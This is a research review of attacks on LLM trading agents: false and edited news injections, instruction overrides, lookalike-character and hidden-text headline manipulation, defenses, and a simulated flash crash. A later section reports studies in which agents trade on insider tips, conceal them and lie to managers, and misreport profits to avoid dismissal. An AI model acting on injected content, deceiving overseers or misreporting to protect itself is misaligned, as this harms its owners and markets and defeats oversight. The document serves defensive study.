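The agent was a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, it received daily prices, indicators calculated from those prices, its current position, the money available and news. Its instructions were to follow price trends, and it answered with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares.

Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision on the ordinary news, then added one false item and ran the agent ten more times. With 25 false items and 15 stocks, this came to 3,750 runs. They used another 3,000 runs to test attempts to override the instructions. To rule out random variation, they also ran the agent 150 times with no added text, and its decision never changed.

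The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a false input produces the trade the adversary wanted. Wang and Saxena use a looser version that counts any change in the action or the number of shares, because they think an adversary can profit from any change. If the agent planned to buy Halden Pumps and a false story about a scandal makes it hold instead, they count the attack as a success even if the adversary wanted a sale.

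In a further 990 runs, each story imitated a particular kind of event, such as a takeover or an earnings report, and was meant to make the agent buy or sell. The decision changed in 543 runs (55 percent), but the agent made the intended trade in only 474 (48 percent). In most of the other runs where the decision changed, bad news led the agent to cancel a purchase rather than sell.

### Differences between stocks and models

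The success rate ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon, partly because of what the agent had planned to do. The rate averaged 68 percent for the ten stocks the agent had planned to hold off on and 48 percent for the five it had planned to buy. The main test used a single trading day, so these gaps are weak evidence about the companies.

The 3,750 runs also overstate the evidence, because they consist of 375 pairs of story and stock, each run ten times. For three stocks the rate was exactly 40.0 percent, as if ten of the 25 stories worked every time and the other 15 never did. If so, the repeats add little, and the test is closer to 375 independent trials than to 3,750. The gap between 62 and 14 percent is still far too large to be luck. The agent had no tools, and leaving out the attacks that tried to misuse them narrows the gap slightly, to 62 against 16 percent.

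Larger models gave only partial protection. In tests of five of the most effective false items on five stocks, the rate was 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 44 percent for GPT-4o and 45 percent for GPT-5. GPT-4o always ignored a set of invented price indicators, presumably because they contradicted the real ones in the same input. Surprisingly for a newer model, GPT-5 changed its decision in nine of 15 such runs. A developer could avoid this error by letting the agent take indicators only from its own price data.

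In all these runs, a label marked the false item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision with the label present. When Wang and Saxena removed the label and put the same text first among the ordinary headlines, Claude changed its decision 46 percent of the time, and three other small or inexpensive models did so 60 to 72 percent of the time. Labeling the attacks in a test can therefore make a cautious model look immune. Wang and Saxena chose mostly cheap, fast models because they expect ordinary investors to use them, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

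### Gullible or responsive

An agent that trades on news should change its plans if a chief executive really is arrested. Wang and Saxena did not measure how often the agent reacted to true stories of the same kind, so we can't tell how much of the 62 percent is gullibility and how much is ordinary responsiveness to news. An agent that ignored all news would score zero, much like the idle agents in TraderBench.

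Some decisions might also change because the input is longer. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, included a control for this when they tested models that forecast events from news articles. Of the forecasts that started below 50 percent, 74 percent rose above it when five false articles were added, 30 percent when five balanced articles on the same topic were added, and about 12 percent in a repeat run with no added articles.

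Extra text probably explains much less for the trading agent, since stories about a different company changed its decision only 7 percent of the time. In another experiment, Wang and Saxena took a story that had always worked and removed signs of credibility, such as the attribution to a source. The claim stayed the same, but the success rate dropped to zero. Such signs can therefore matter a great deal, though this test covered only one story about one stock and they may not always matter.

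In a replay by Wang and Saxena, the agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. Each story pushing it to buy led to an order of about $16,000, but a single story hardly affected the final balance. When the stories continued for two months, agents pushed to buy ended with an average of $1,309 more than undisturbed agents, and agents pushed to sell ended with $309 less. Micron stock accounted for more than half of the gain. The agents pushed to buy also took on more risk, as their maximum drawdown increased by 7.9 percentage points.

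### Other ways of changing the news

Na and colleagues used a stricter count for their system of cooperating agents. They replaced 10 percent of the news articles with invented ones and counted only the days on which the system switched to the decision they wanted. It switched on 21.8 percent of the possible days when they wanted a sale and on 19.1 percent when they wanted a purchase. Replacing 80 percent of the articles raised the purchase rate to only 30.6 percent, perhaps because the agents also read prices and social media posts.

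An attacker can also edit real stories instead of inventing them. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to real bitcoin news, for example to a figure or a stated cause. Its program kept only edits that stayed close to the original and were hard to detect, and it favored the kinds of edit that had changed the agent's earlier decisions. False items made up 69.00 percent of what the agent retrieved, and 26.67 percent of its decisions changed. But the program also altered the agent's instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence, so the changed decisions can't be attributed to the news alone. Someone who can only publish stories could not carry out the whole attack.

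In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways that human readers cannot see. Their target was a conventional trading program that uses a language model to match headlines to companies and score their tone. Lookalike letters in a company's name made the matching fail 99 percent of the time, and hidden text made the tone score wrong 67 percent of the time. The program still made a profit, but manipulating headlines on only one day in a 14-month simulation reduced its cumulative return by about 3 percent on average and its annual return by 17.7 percentage points in the worst case.

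| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One added false item | Any change in action or quantity | 62% |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of the news articles | A switch to the decision the adversary wanted | 19–22% |
| Liu and colleagues | Edited news and the agent's instructions | Any change of decision | 26.67% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Headlines on one day | Lost return | About 3% on average |

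The studies count different things on different systems, so their results can't be used to rank the attacks by danger. TradeTrap measured only the month's returns in its fake-news run. The stricter definition lowers the 62 percent rate to the 48 percent calculated above, which is still more than twice Na and colleagues' rate of about 20 percent. The remaining difference could come from the model, the other evidence available or the number of agents.

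### Can a filter recognize a false story from its text?

Wang and Saxena argue that a filter that reads only the text of one item cannot separate false news from real news. A true report of an arrest and a false one can match word for word and differ only in whether the arrest happened. The signs of credibility that make an agent believe a false story also appear in real breaking news, so a filter that blocks stories with those signs will block real news too.

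This is clearly right for identical texts. How closely false stories resemble real ones in practice has to be measured, and Wang and Saxena did not test a filter. Their experiment with credibility signs shows what the agent responds to, but a filter might use other features of the text. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes research in which genuine financial articles focused on accounting more often than fake ones did, in 88 percent of cases. This difference might help a filter judge long articles, but probably not a post of one or two sentences.

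Lu and Zhang tested a filter that blocks articles whose wording is unusually predictable, a common feature of machine-written text. When set to block 5 percent of real articles, it caught every false one. After they varied the writing, it caught only 31 percent, and the false articles that got through still pushed 67 percent of the forecasts past the threshold. Wang and Saxena's claim is therefore too strong for careless adversaries, but it looks about right for those who know how the filter works.

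Keeping only the most relevant articles made the problem worse, since it mainly removed real ones. A model rated the false articles 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average and the real ones 3.4, because the false articles were written for the question.

A filter must also prevent more in losses from false stories than it forgoes in gains by blocking real ones. Suppose an agent receives 1,020 urgent stories a year, of which 20 are false, and each false story it acts on costs $1,000.

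| Filter | False stories missed | Real stories blocked | Total cost if a blocked real story costs $100 | Total cost if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Lenient (catches 50% of false stories, blocks 1% of real ones) | 10 | 10 | $11,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict (catches 90%, blocks 5%) | 2 | 50 | $7,000 | $27,000 |

The strict filter is the best choice if missing a real story costs little, but it is worse than no filter if each miss costs $500. Because false stories are rare, a filter that wrongly blocks only 5 percent of real stories still blocks 50 of them to stop 18 false ones. If the text gave no clue about whether a story was false, as in Wang and Saxena's argument, a filter that caught 90 percent of the false stories would also block 900 real ones. The total cost would be $92,000 even if each missed real story cost only $100. Wang and Saxena therefore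 recommend comparing defenses at the same false-positive rate, which here is the share of real stories blocked.

### Checking who published the story

A provenance check compares a story with information from outside its text. For example, an agent could be set to act on a claim about Halden's accounts only if the claim matches a filing in EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database. This would block a forged press release, but it would also block a newspaper's genuine scoop, and it would miss a false statement in the company's own filing. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a story came from and compared it with other outlets.

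Filtering articles by publisher name is not enough, because an adversary can fake the name. When Lu and Zhang restricted a forecaster to the 2,000 most common publishers in their collection, the success rate of false articles from obscure sites fell from 74 to 14 percent, close to random variation. It rose to 77 percent when they relabeled the same articles with names from the approved list. Articles moved the model's forecasts equally whether the label named a major news agency or an unknown site, so ordinary software has to check the source, for instance by verifying the website's address or a digital signature.

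Corroboration works only if the sources are independent, so ten websites that repeat one post should count as a single source. Lu and Zhang had a model make a separate forecast from each article and took the median. One false article then succeeded 18 percent of the time, but five succeeded 52 percent of the time because they outnumbered the real ones.

A developer can also limit the damage without deciding whether a story is true. Wang and Saxena suggest capping the size of any trade that rests on an unverified claim. A cap of 5 percent of $20,000 in buying power would limit the agent's order to $1,000 of stock instead of about $16,000. If the price moved 10 percent against it, the agent would lose $100 instead of about $1,600.

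### Whether more agents help

Wang and Saxena also gave false stories to teams of agents whose last member was the same trader. They tested eight stocks and compared each team's decision with the one it made on ordinary news.

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 31% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to the trader | 10% |
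| Three analysts debate for two rounds before the trader decides | 84% |

The false claim still appeared in the agents' messages in every run. With an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did not act on the claim. In the debate, the trader took the analysts' agreement as support for the claim, although all three had read the same false item.

Wang and Saxena did not test the aggregator on genuine breaking news. They treat it as a defense that blocks practically no real news because the team using it made the same decisions on ordinary news as the single agent. But the aggregator reads the same feed as the other agents, so if a true report and a false one look alike, it should play down both. Its 10 percent figure may partly reflect a weak reaction to any sudden news.

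Na and colleagues found that the effect of using a team of agents depends on the model and on the direction of the trade. With GPT-4.1, attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded 29 to 48 percent of the time against the four team arrangements, compared with 70 percent against a single agent. When three analysts voted, false news produced a sale on only 0.7 percent of the possible days but a purchase on 44.2 percent. At least one other analyst already favored buying on a similar share of days, so one misled analyst was enough to complete a majority.

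Letting analysts revise their reports after reading one another's gave the lowest success rate for purchases with GPT-4.1 (14.2 percent), but the highest with Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model (85.4 percent). Wang and Saxena report that *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that a suitable arrangement of agents and instructions for the coordinating agent can dampen the effect of false posts. More agents seem to help when one of them has to weigh the claim against other evidence, but to help little when they only repeat it to one another.

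### Hallucination and the careful human trader

Acting on a false story, such as the forged press release about Halden, is misplaced trust, but a deceived agent can also hallucinate. Lu and Zhang asked a model whether Tether, a company that issues a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. Five false articles raised its estimate from 15 to 95 percent, while a prediction market put the chance at 9 percent. In such cases the model called the false articles "recent confirmed developments". If an article only reports an event, a model that calls the event confirmed is hallucinating, because no source supports that claim. Requiring the agent to name an independent source that confirms the event would expose the hallucination.

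None of these studies gave the same stories to human traders, so they don't show that people would do better. A careful trader who read about an investigation into Halden would probably look for a company statement, a second outlet with its own reporting and any halt in trading. Wang and Saxena object that such checks take time, while the advantage from news can disappear within seconds or minutes. But in their own experiment, the agent used daily prices and its orders went through at the next market opening, so it would normally have had hours to check.

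A careful trader might still sell before checking. Suppose the trader owns 40 Halden shares trading at $40. If the story is true, the price will fall to $30, and selling now avoids a $400 loss. If the story is false and the trader has to buy the shares back at $40.80, selling loses $32. By the break-even formula, selling makes sense if the story has more than about a 7 percent chance of being true.

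Now suppose other investors have already reacted and the price is down to $32. Selling saves only $80 if the story is true, and costs $320 if it is false and the price returns to $40. Selling is now worthwhile only if the story is more than 80 percent likely to be true. An agent that sells on any alarming headline would sell in both situations.

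## One false headline and hundreds of agents: a simulated flash crash

An agent that sells 40 Halden shares because of a false story mostly harms its owner. If hundreds of agents read the same story and sell the same share within minutes, they push its price down, and anyone else who sells then loses money too. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how three recent models react to a false headline, then let up to 800 agents with the same reactions trade in a simulated market. With 300 or more agents, one false headline caused a flash crash in every run.

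### How three models reacted to one headline

The models were gpt-5.6-luna from OpenAI, deepseek-v4-flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gemini-3.5-flash from Google (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini for short). Each managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or ExxonMobil. It received recent prices and the profit or loss on its position, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold and how many shares to trade.

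The researchers varied the price change over the last five minutes, using nine values from −6 to +6 percent. The agent either had just bought the shares or was down 3 percent on them. It received either no news or one unsourced report that the SEC, the US securities regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. With three stocks, this made 108 situations, and each model answered each one three times.

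With the headline present, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. DeepSeek and Gemini did so at every price change tested, even though selling needs much stronger evidence once the price has already fallen, as in the earlier Halden example.

Without the headline, the models behaved differently from each other. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold 89 percent of the time when the price had dropped 6 percent and its position was at a loss. Gemini bought after some falls if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

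Wang and Saxena also gave Luna and DeepSeek headlines about a lowered profit forecast and a chief executive's resignation, and tried a second prompt that imitated a team with analysts and a cautious risk manager. DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of headline and prompt, and Luna in at least 20. With the team prompt and no headline, the models sold in only four or five of 27 cases, so the headline caused most of the sales. But the researchers did not include a confirmed report of the same events, so the rates don't separate gullibility from ordinary responsiveness to news. Their study of single agents had the same limitation.

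### Four hoaxes that moved real markets

The models also read four hoaxes that had fooled real investors. In 2000, a forged press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, to report explosions at the White House, and the false report cut the value of US stocks by $136 billion within minutes. In 2022, a fake account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly announced free insulin. In 2023, a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled the stock market.

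| False item | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, with another company's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, with "the President" for "Barack Obama" | At most 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | At most 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the AP tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of them it wrote that the item needed confirmation. A careful human trader might well have done the same. But Luna sold every time on the Emulex press release, which it couldn't confirm either. The reason may be the press release format, or the subject, which was accounting trouble at one company rather than an explosion. In either case, a forger could choose the kind of story that leads Luna to sell.

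The AP tweet also exposed a problem with testing models on famous hoaxes. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold 28 percent of the time. In 98 of the 116 replies in which it did not sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the name was changed to "the President", it sold 96 percent of the time. Gemini apparently remembered the event instead of judging the claim, which is an example of look-ahead. The Eli Lilly tweet kept its original wording and company, so memory may also explain some of the low rates for Luna and DeepSeek.

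Every model that sold on a hoax was a deceived agent, not a hallucinating one.

### How the simulated market sets a price

The simulated market trades one share with a true value of $100 for an hour, in steps of one second. Each second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount.

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 per share. Value traders, who know the true value, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.

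Simple arithmetic, which is not from the paper, helps explain the results. If a large investor sells 120,000 shares over 600 seconds, or 200 a second, the price falls until value traders are buying 200 shares a second. This happens when the price is 200 / 80 = $2.50 below the true value. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6 percent. For a faster sale of 220,000 shares over 300 seconds, or about 733 a second, the expected fall is $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2 percent.

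Wang and Saxena then added agents with 300 shares each. Each agent makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. They chose this interval because TradingAgents, a popular free trading system, took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration. The agents normally buy and sell with the probabilities measured in the first experiment, rather than calling a model during the simulation. Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving the false headline, because 14 of the 15 published designs that the researchers reviewed use news. The researchers ran each main setting 50 times.

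With 400 DeepSeek agents, about 373 receive the headline and sell 112,000 shares within 240 seconds, an average of 467 a second. If those sales were spread evenly over that time, the price would fall by about $5.80. In the simulation, it fell by 9.6 percent.

Most of the difference probably comes from the size of the orders and the rising price impact. An agent sells its 300 shares in one order, which lowers the price by 12 cents. Value traders respond to a 12-cent gap by buying only about ten shares a second, so several orders in quick succession can push the price well below its average before they catch up. These jumps also make the market more volatile, and volatility can raise the price impact up to fivefold, at which point a single agent's order lowers the price by 60 cents. The researchers included this effect because buyers also became scarcer as volatility rose in the real flash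 crash of 2010.

Variations on the experiment support this explanation. In the standard market, 200 agents caused a crash in more than 90 percent of runs. They caused no crashes when the price impact stayed constant or when each agent split its sale into four equal orders.

### From rare to certain between 100 and 300 agents

The researchers count a price drop to at least 5 percent below the true value as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a crash in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 30 percent with 150 and 92 percent with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed. The rates for Luna and Gemini were within 8 percentage points of these.

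In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 until the first orders arrived four minutes after the headline. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as value traders bought. The recovery did not help owners whose agents had already sold. In such runs, agents sold 63 percent of their owners' shares at least 5 percent below true value, and owners lost an average of 5.2 percent of their holdings, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 position. Someone who had sold borrowed shares before posting the headline could have profited by buying them back during the crash, without hacking any agent.

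The real hoaxes had similar effects. After the Emulex press release, 200 agents built on any of the three models crashed the market in 92 percent of runs. After the AP tweet or the Pentagon report, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents crashed it every time. The same two hoaxes had no effect in a market of Luna agents, because those agents kept their shares.

A developer who tests one agent at a time could easily miss this danger, because one agent's sale barely moves the price. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system.

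### Crashes that start without a false story

During a large sale in the American market on May 6, 2010, high-frequency traders passed what they had bought back and forth among themselves. Prices fell about 9 percent and nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes, but prices then recovered. The simulated sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes reproduces a fall of this size without any agents.

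Adding DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 percent to 13.8 percent with 200 agents, 17.3 percent with 400 and 23.7 percent with 800. Gemini agents deepened it much less, because they also did some buying as the price fell, and Luna agents did not deepen it at all. DeepSeek agents also turned the smaller, ten-minute sale into a flash crash in 32 percent of runs with 200 agents and 94 percent with 300.

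These agents hold no false beliefs, since the price has dropped and their positions are at a loss. A single agent that sells to avoid further losses may be making a reasonable choice. But many agents respond to the same price in the same way, and each sale gives the others another reason to sell. These correlated decisions cause the damage, and checking facts more carefully would not prevent it.

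Faster agents would not prevent such a crash either. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the 2010-sized fall deepened to 35.9 percent, because more of them sold while the price was still dropping.

### Automatic halts, loss limits and corroboration

Wang and Saxena tested three controls, separately and together, on 400 agents. The table shows the average maximum price drop with DeepSeek agents.

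| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt is ordinary software that freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually fast. The threshold is three standard deviations of the price changes in a calm minute. The halt doesn't wait for the model, so it can stop orders the model has already decided on. It was the only control that worked well on its own against all three shocks.

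The halt also stops some harmless trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because Gemini's own purchases moved the price. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations lowered these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. At this threshold, the halt and the loss limits together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall in the market without agents.

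The hard loss limits cap a position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. They use the broker's prices, so a false price in the agent's text can't disable them. The limits worked less well against the false headline because agents sold before losing anything, and 6 percent of those runs still crashed.

A loss limit has to halt the agent's trading, not sell its shares. Many investors use a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. If all 400 agents sell at almost the same time, their 120,000 shares lower the price by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, even before the price impact rises. A real exchange would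 probably interrupt such an abrupt fall, so the simulated collapse may be exaggerated, but it is plausible that sales would trigger more sales.

Corroboration prevents the headline crash completely, but this result is largely built into the simulation. The false headline has no second source, so agents with this control never act on it. In a test where the check failed for half of 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed. This is expected, since 200 agents are usually enough to cause a crash. Adding the halt and the loss limits prevented all of these crashes.

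Checking only the name of the source would probably have missed all four real hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. Corroboration also would not help with the two large sales, where the agents react to true prices.

To test whether a halt would trap investors in a falling share when the bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the halt and the limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

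This result depends on how slow the agents are. By the formula above, value traders close half of any gap in about 20 seconds, so an agent that decides every four minutes usually sells after the price already reflects the news. In a market where prices adjust to news more slowly, a halt could cost investors more.

### Why the exchange did not pause trading

American exchanges already pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too sharply. The stock cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

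In the simulation, this rule never triggered a pause in 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the band moved down with it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2 percent without a pause. The four real hoaxes also triggered no pauses in 1,500 runs.

The rule did react to the 2010-sized sale, pausing trading about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pauses reduced the fall from 17.3 percent to 12.9 percent, but the halt and the loss limits together brought it back down to 9.2 percent.

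### What published trading agents include

The three controls correspond to gaps that Wang and Saxena found in published research using a framework they call FARSIGHT. Two reviewers rated 15 academic trading agents on four measures of robustness in a crash and five of security. No design received full credit on any robustness measure, and 39 of the 60 robustness ratings gave no credit. None of the papers described a halt that works without the model. The reviewers initially agreed on 126 of the 135 ratings, so the ratings seem fairly consistent. But a low rating means only that the paper doesn't describe a control, and a running system might still have it.

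Seven of the 15 designs have published code. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 examine each release three times and checked its main findings against the code. None of the seven enforces a position limit outside the model, but none contains code for sending an order to a broker either. The missing limits become dangerous when someone connects such a program to a real account without adding them.

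Some safeguards described in the papers were missing or inactive in the code. QuantAgent's release has neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss its paper describes, and FinMem's released prompt disables its cautious mode. Unused code can also be dangerous if it becomes active again. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when one server ran an abandoned function that sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes.

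Conventional traders already work under stricter rules. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their open orders at once. An agent that trades through a broker therefore has some protection even if it has no safeguards of its own. But selling 300 shares it already owns would probably not exceed a broker's credit or capital limits, so they would do little against the simulated headline crash.

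### How realistic is the simulation?

The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on how much trading the market can absorb. In the simulation, selling $12 million of shares in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, roughly as it would for a thinly traded stock. But the models made their decisions about Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and ExxonMobil, whose shares are much easier to sell in large amounts.

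When the researchers made the market five times deeper, 1,500 agents still crashed it in every run. They note that 1,500 is only about 1 percent of the agentic accounts Robinhood has reported. But each agent would need to hold about $30,000 of the same stock and follow the same model's decisions. That may be possible for a popular small company but seems unlikely for most stocks.

Varying the agents' timing raised the number needed to crash the market but did not remove the danger. The standard agents all have a cycle of 240 seconds, so they all sell within four minutes. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97 percent.

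The agents' behavior is also based on a small sample. For each combination of price change, headline and position, the researchers had nine answers from a model, three for each of three stocks. They resampled these answers to see how much the results could vary. The headline crash changed little, since DeepSeek and Gemini had sold every time. The 2010-sized fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent in most samples. But with 800 Gemini agents, the share of smaller sales that turned into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so that result is almost useless as a prediction.

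Fixed probabilities seem to be an acceptable shortcut, at least for Luna. In a live check, Luna made each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' sales had already changed. With 200 agents, nine of ten runs crashed, the same as with fixed probabilities.

These simple agents may not resemble the ones people use. They can't search for a second source, so Luna's requests for confirmation could only result in holding the shares. A real agent with a news search might look for confirmation and sell less often, or find copies of the same hoax and sell more confidently. The value traders are also unrealistic because they always know the true value and never panic, which makes the simulated market calmer than a real one could be.

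Xia and colleagues regard such simulations mainly as a way to generate hypotheses about market stress. That seems right for the exact number of agents, but the comparison between controls is more useful because the halt and the loss limits together worked in all 15 variations of the market and its agents.

### Would a greater variety of agents help?

Mixing Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini to make the agents act less alike helped little against the headline, since all three usually sell on it. With 200 agents, 92 percent of runs still crashed. The mix did reduce the 2010-sized fall with 400 agents to 12.8 percent, because Luna doesn't sell in response to prices.

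Giving DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities helped more. Some, such as a long-term saver, held their shares, and only 4 percent of headline runs with 200 agents crashed, though every headline run with 400 agents still did. The personalities also created a new problem with Luna. Its agents had not reacted to price changes until some of them became momentum traders. With 400 agents in this mix, the smaller sale caused a crash in every run.

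In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues replaced conventional algorithmic traders in a simulated market with language models of varying ability. The models could make the market more stable, but this benefit disappeared when they relied on the same misleading information. The market could then become less stable than one with only random, uninformed traders. More capable models also acted more alike, so replacing a weak model with a better one could increase the risk to the market even if it improved each agent's decisions.

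Experiments without a shared false signal are more reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models in a type of market experiment in which people often produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the true value. But their final portfolio values varied less than those of human traders, which suggests that they used less varied strategies. Agents that behave similarly can therefore keep a market stable while their information is good and still cause a crash when many of them receive the same false headline.

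An agent's own results may not reveal its part in this. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) analyzes a simple trader that follows the herd and sells a fixed part of its full position after each large loss. If it sells a quarter each time, it can have large losses for at most four periods in a row, because it then has no shares left. In the same model, more herding makes stress in the whole market last longer. The trader's record would show only short runs of large losses, even though its sales had helped prolong the fall for everyone else.

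## Pressure to make money: a simulated trader and a simulated shop

The agents in the simulated crash made bad trades because of what they read about a share. An owner's demands could also make an agent behave badly, if it can meet them only by breaking a rule or hiding a loss. Researchers have studied agents that have to earn money at a simulated trading desk and in a simulated vending machine business.

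### A trading agent with an inside tip

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act as an investment manager under pressure to perform. The agent received a tip about a merger that was not yet public. Trading on such a tip is illegal in most large markets. According to Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), GPT-4 would trade on the tip and then omit the tip from its report to its manager, although nothing in the prompt told it to lie. Its instructions ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades, and the wording substantially changed how often it traded on the tip, even though the pressure to perform stayed the same.

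In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues repeated the scenario with seven freely downloadable models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The agent decided whether to trade, explained its decision to its manager and then answered a direct question about whether it had known of the merger in advance. They tested four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, running each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. They also tested teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third made the decision. Another language model graded the results.

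| Behavior | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the tip in the report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept concealing it when asked directly, among runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams traded on the tip much more often, but once they had traded, they concealed it about as often. The division of work may partly explain why they traded on it more, because the first agent's job included passing on private information.

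Onyame and colleagues varied the pressure while keeping the market and the tip the same. In the harshest condition, which they call existential pressure, single agents kept up a false account in 36 percent of runs. The overall rate was 31.0 percent, which implies an average of about 30 percent in the other four conditions. Instructions mattered much more, with a rate of 60 percent when agents were told to pursue the goal ruthlessly and an average of about 21 percent under the other three sets of instructions.

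Teams were far more sensitive to the threat. Existential pressure raised their rate to 87 percent, from an average of about 56 percent in the other conditions. Even when told to act ethically, teams under this pressure kept up a false account in 80 percent of runs, compared with about 9 percent for single agents. The other four conditions also involved pressure, because they changed how likely detection seemed or how firmly the agent had already refused. The comparisons therefore show the effect of a harsher threat, but not how often agents would deceive their manager without pressure.

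All seven models date from 2024 or 2025. Shkolnikov repeated the reporting part of the scenario with two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. No published replication seems to cover the leading commercial models of 2026.

### When a false report is a lie

Suppose an agent buys Halden Pumps shares because of a tip about a takeover, then tells its owner that the price chart looked promising. If the tip is still in its input, the agent has evidence that its account is false. In a hallucination, by contrast, the model treats the false statement as fact. Asking the agent to check its records might correct a hallucination but would do little about a lie, because the agent already has the correct record.

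It is harder to test whether an agent is lying about its reasons than about facts. Shkolnikov points out that a model may construct an explanation for an earlier choice only when asked, so a false reason doesn't prove that the model knew the real one. But the agent can read in its own input whether a tip arrived before the trade. Its answers to the manager's direct question are therefore better evidence of lying than its first report.

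*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lying from ignorance by testing a model on the same fact twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to deceive. If the model is right the first time and wrong the second, it has contradicted its own belief. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is probably mistaken.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) makes a similar comparison using four models, which had to calculate a company's yearly profit after reading that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the two profitable years correctly, but each sometimes reported a false profit for the three years with losses. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because the errors occurred only in the years when a correct answer threatened the model's position.

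Chance can also produce a false answer, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov used simple questions to measure the probability each model assigned to the true answer before the software made its random choice. When the software could choose the false answer, it did so about one time in five, even though the models often assigned the true answer a higher probability. Random choice alone is unlikely to explain a concealment rate above 90 percent.

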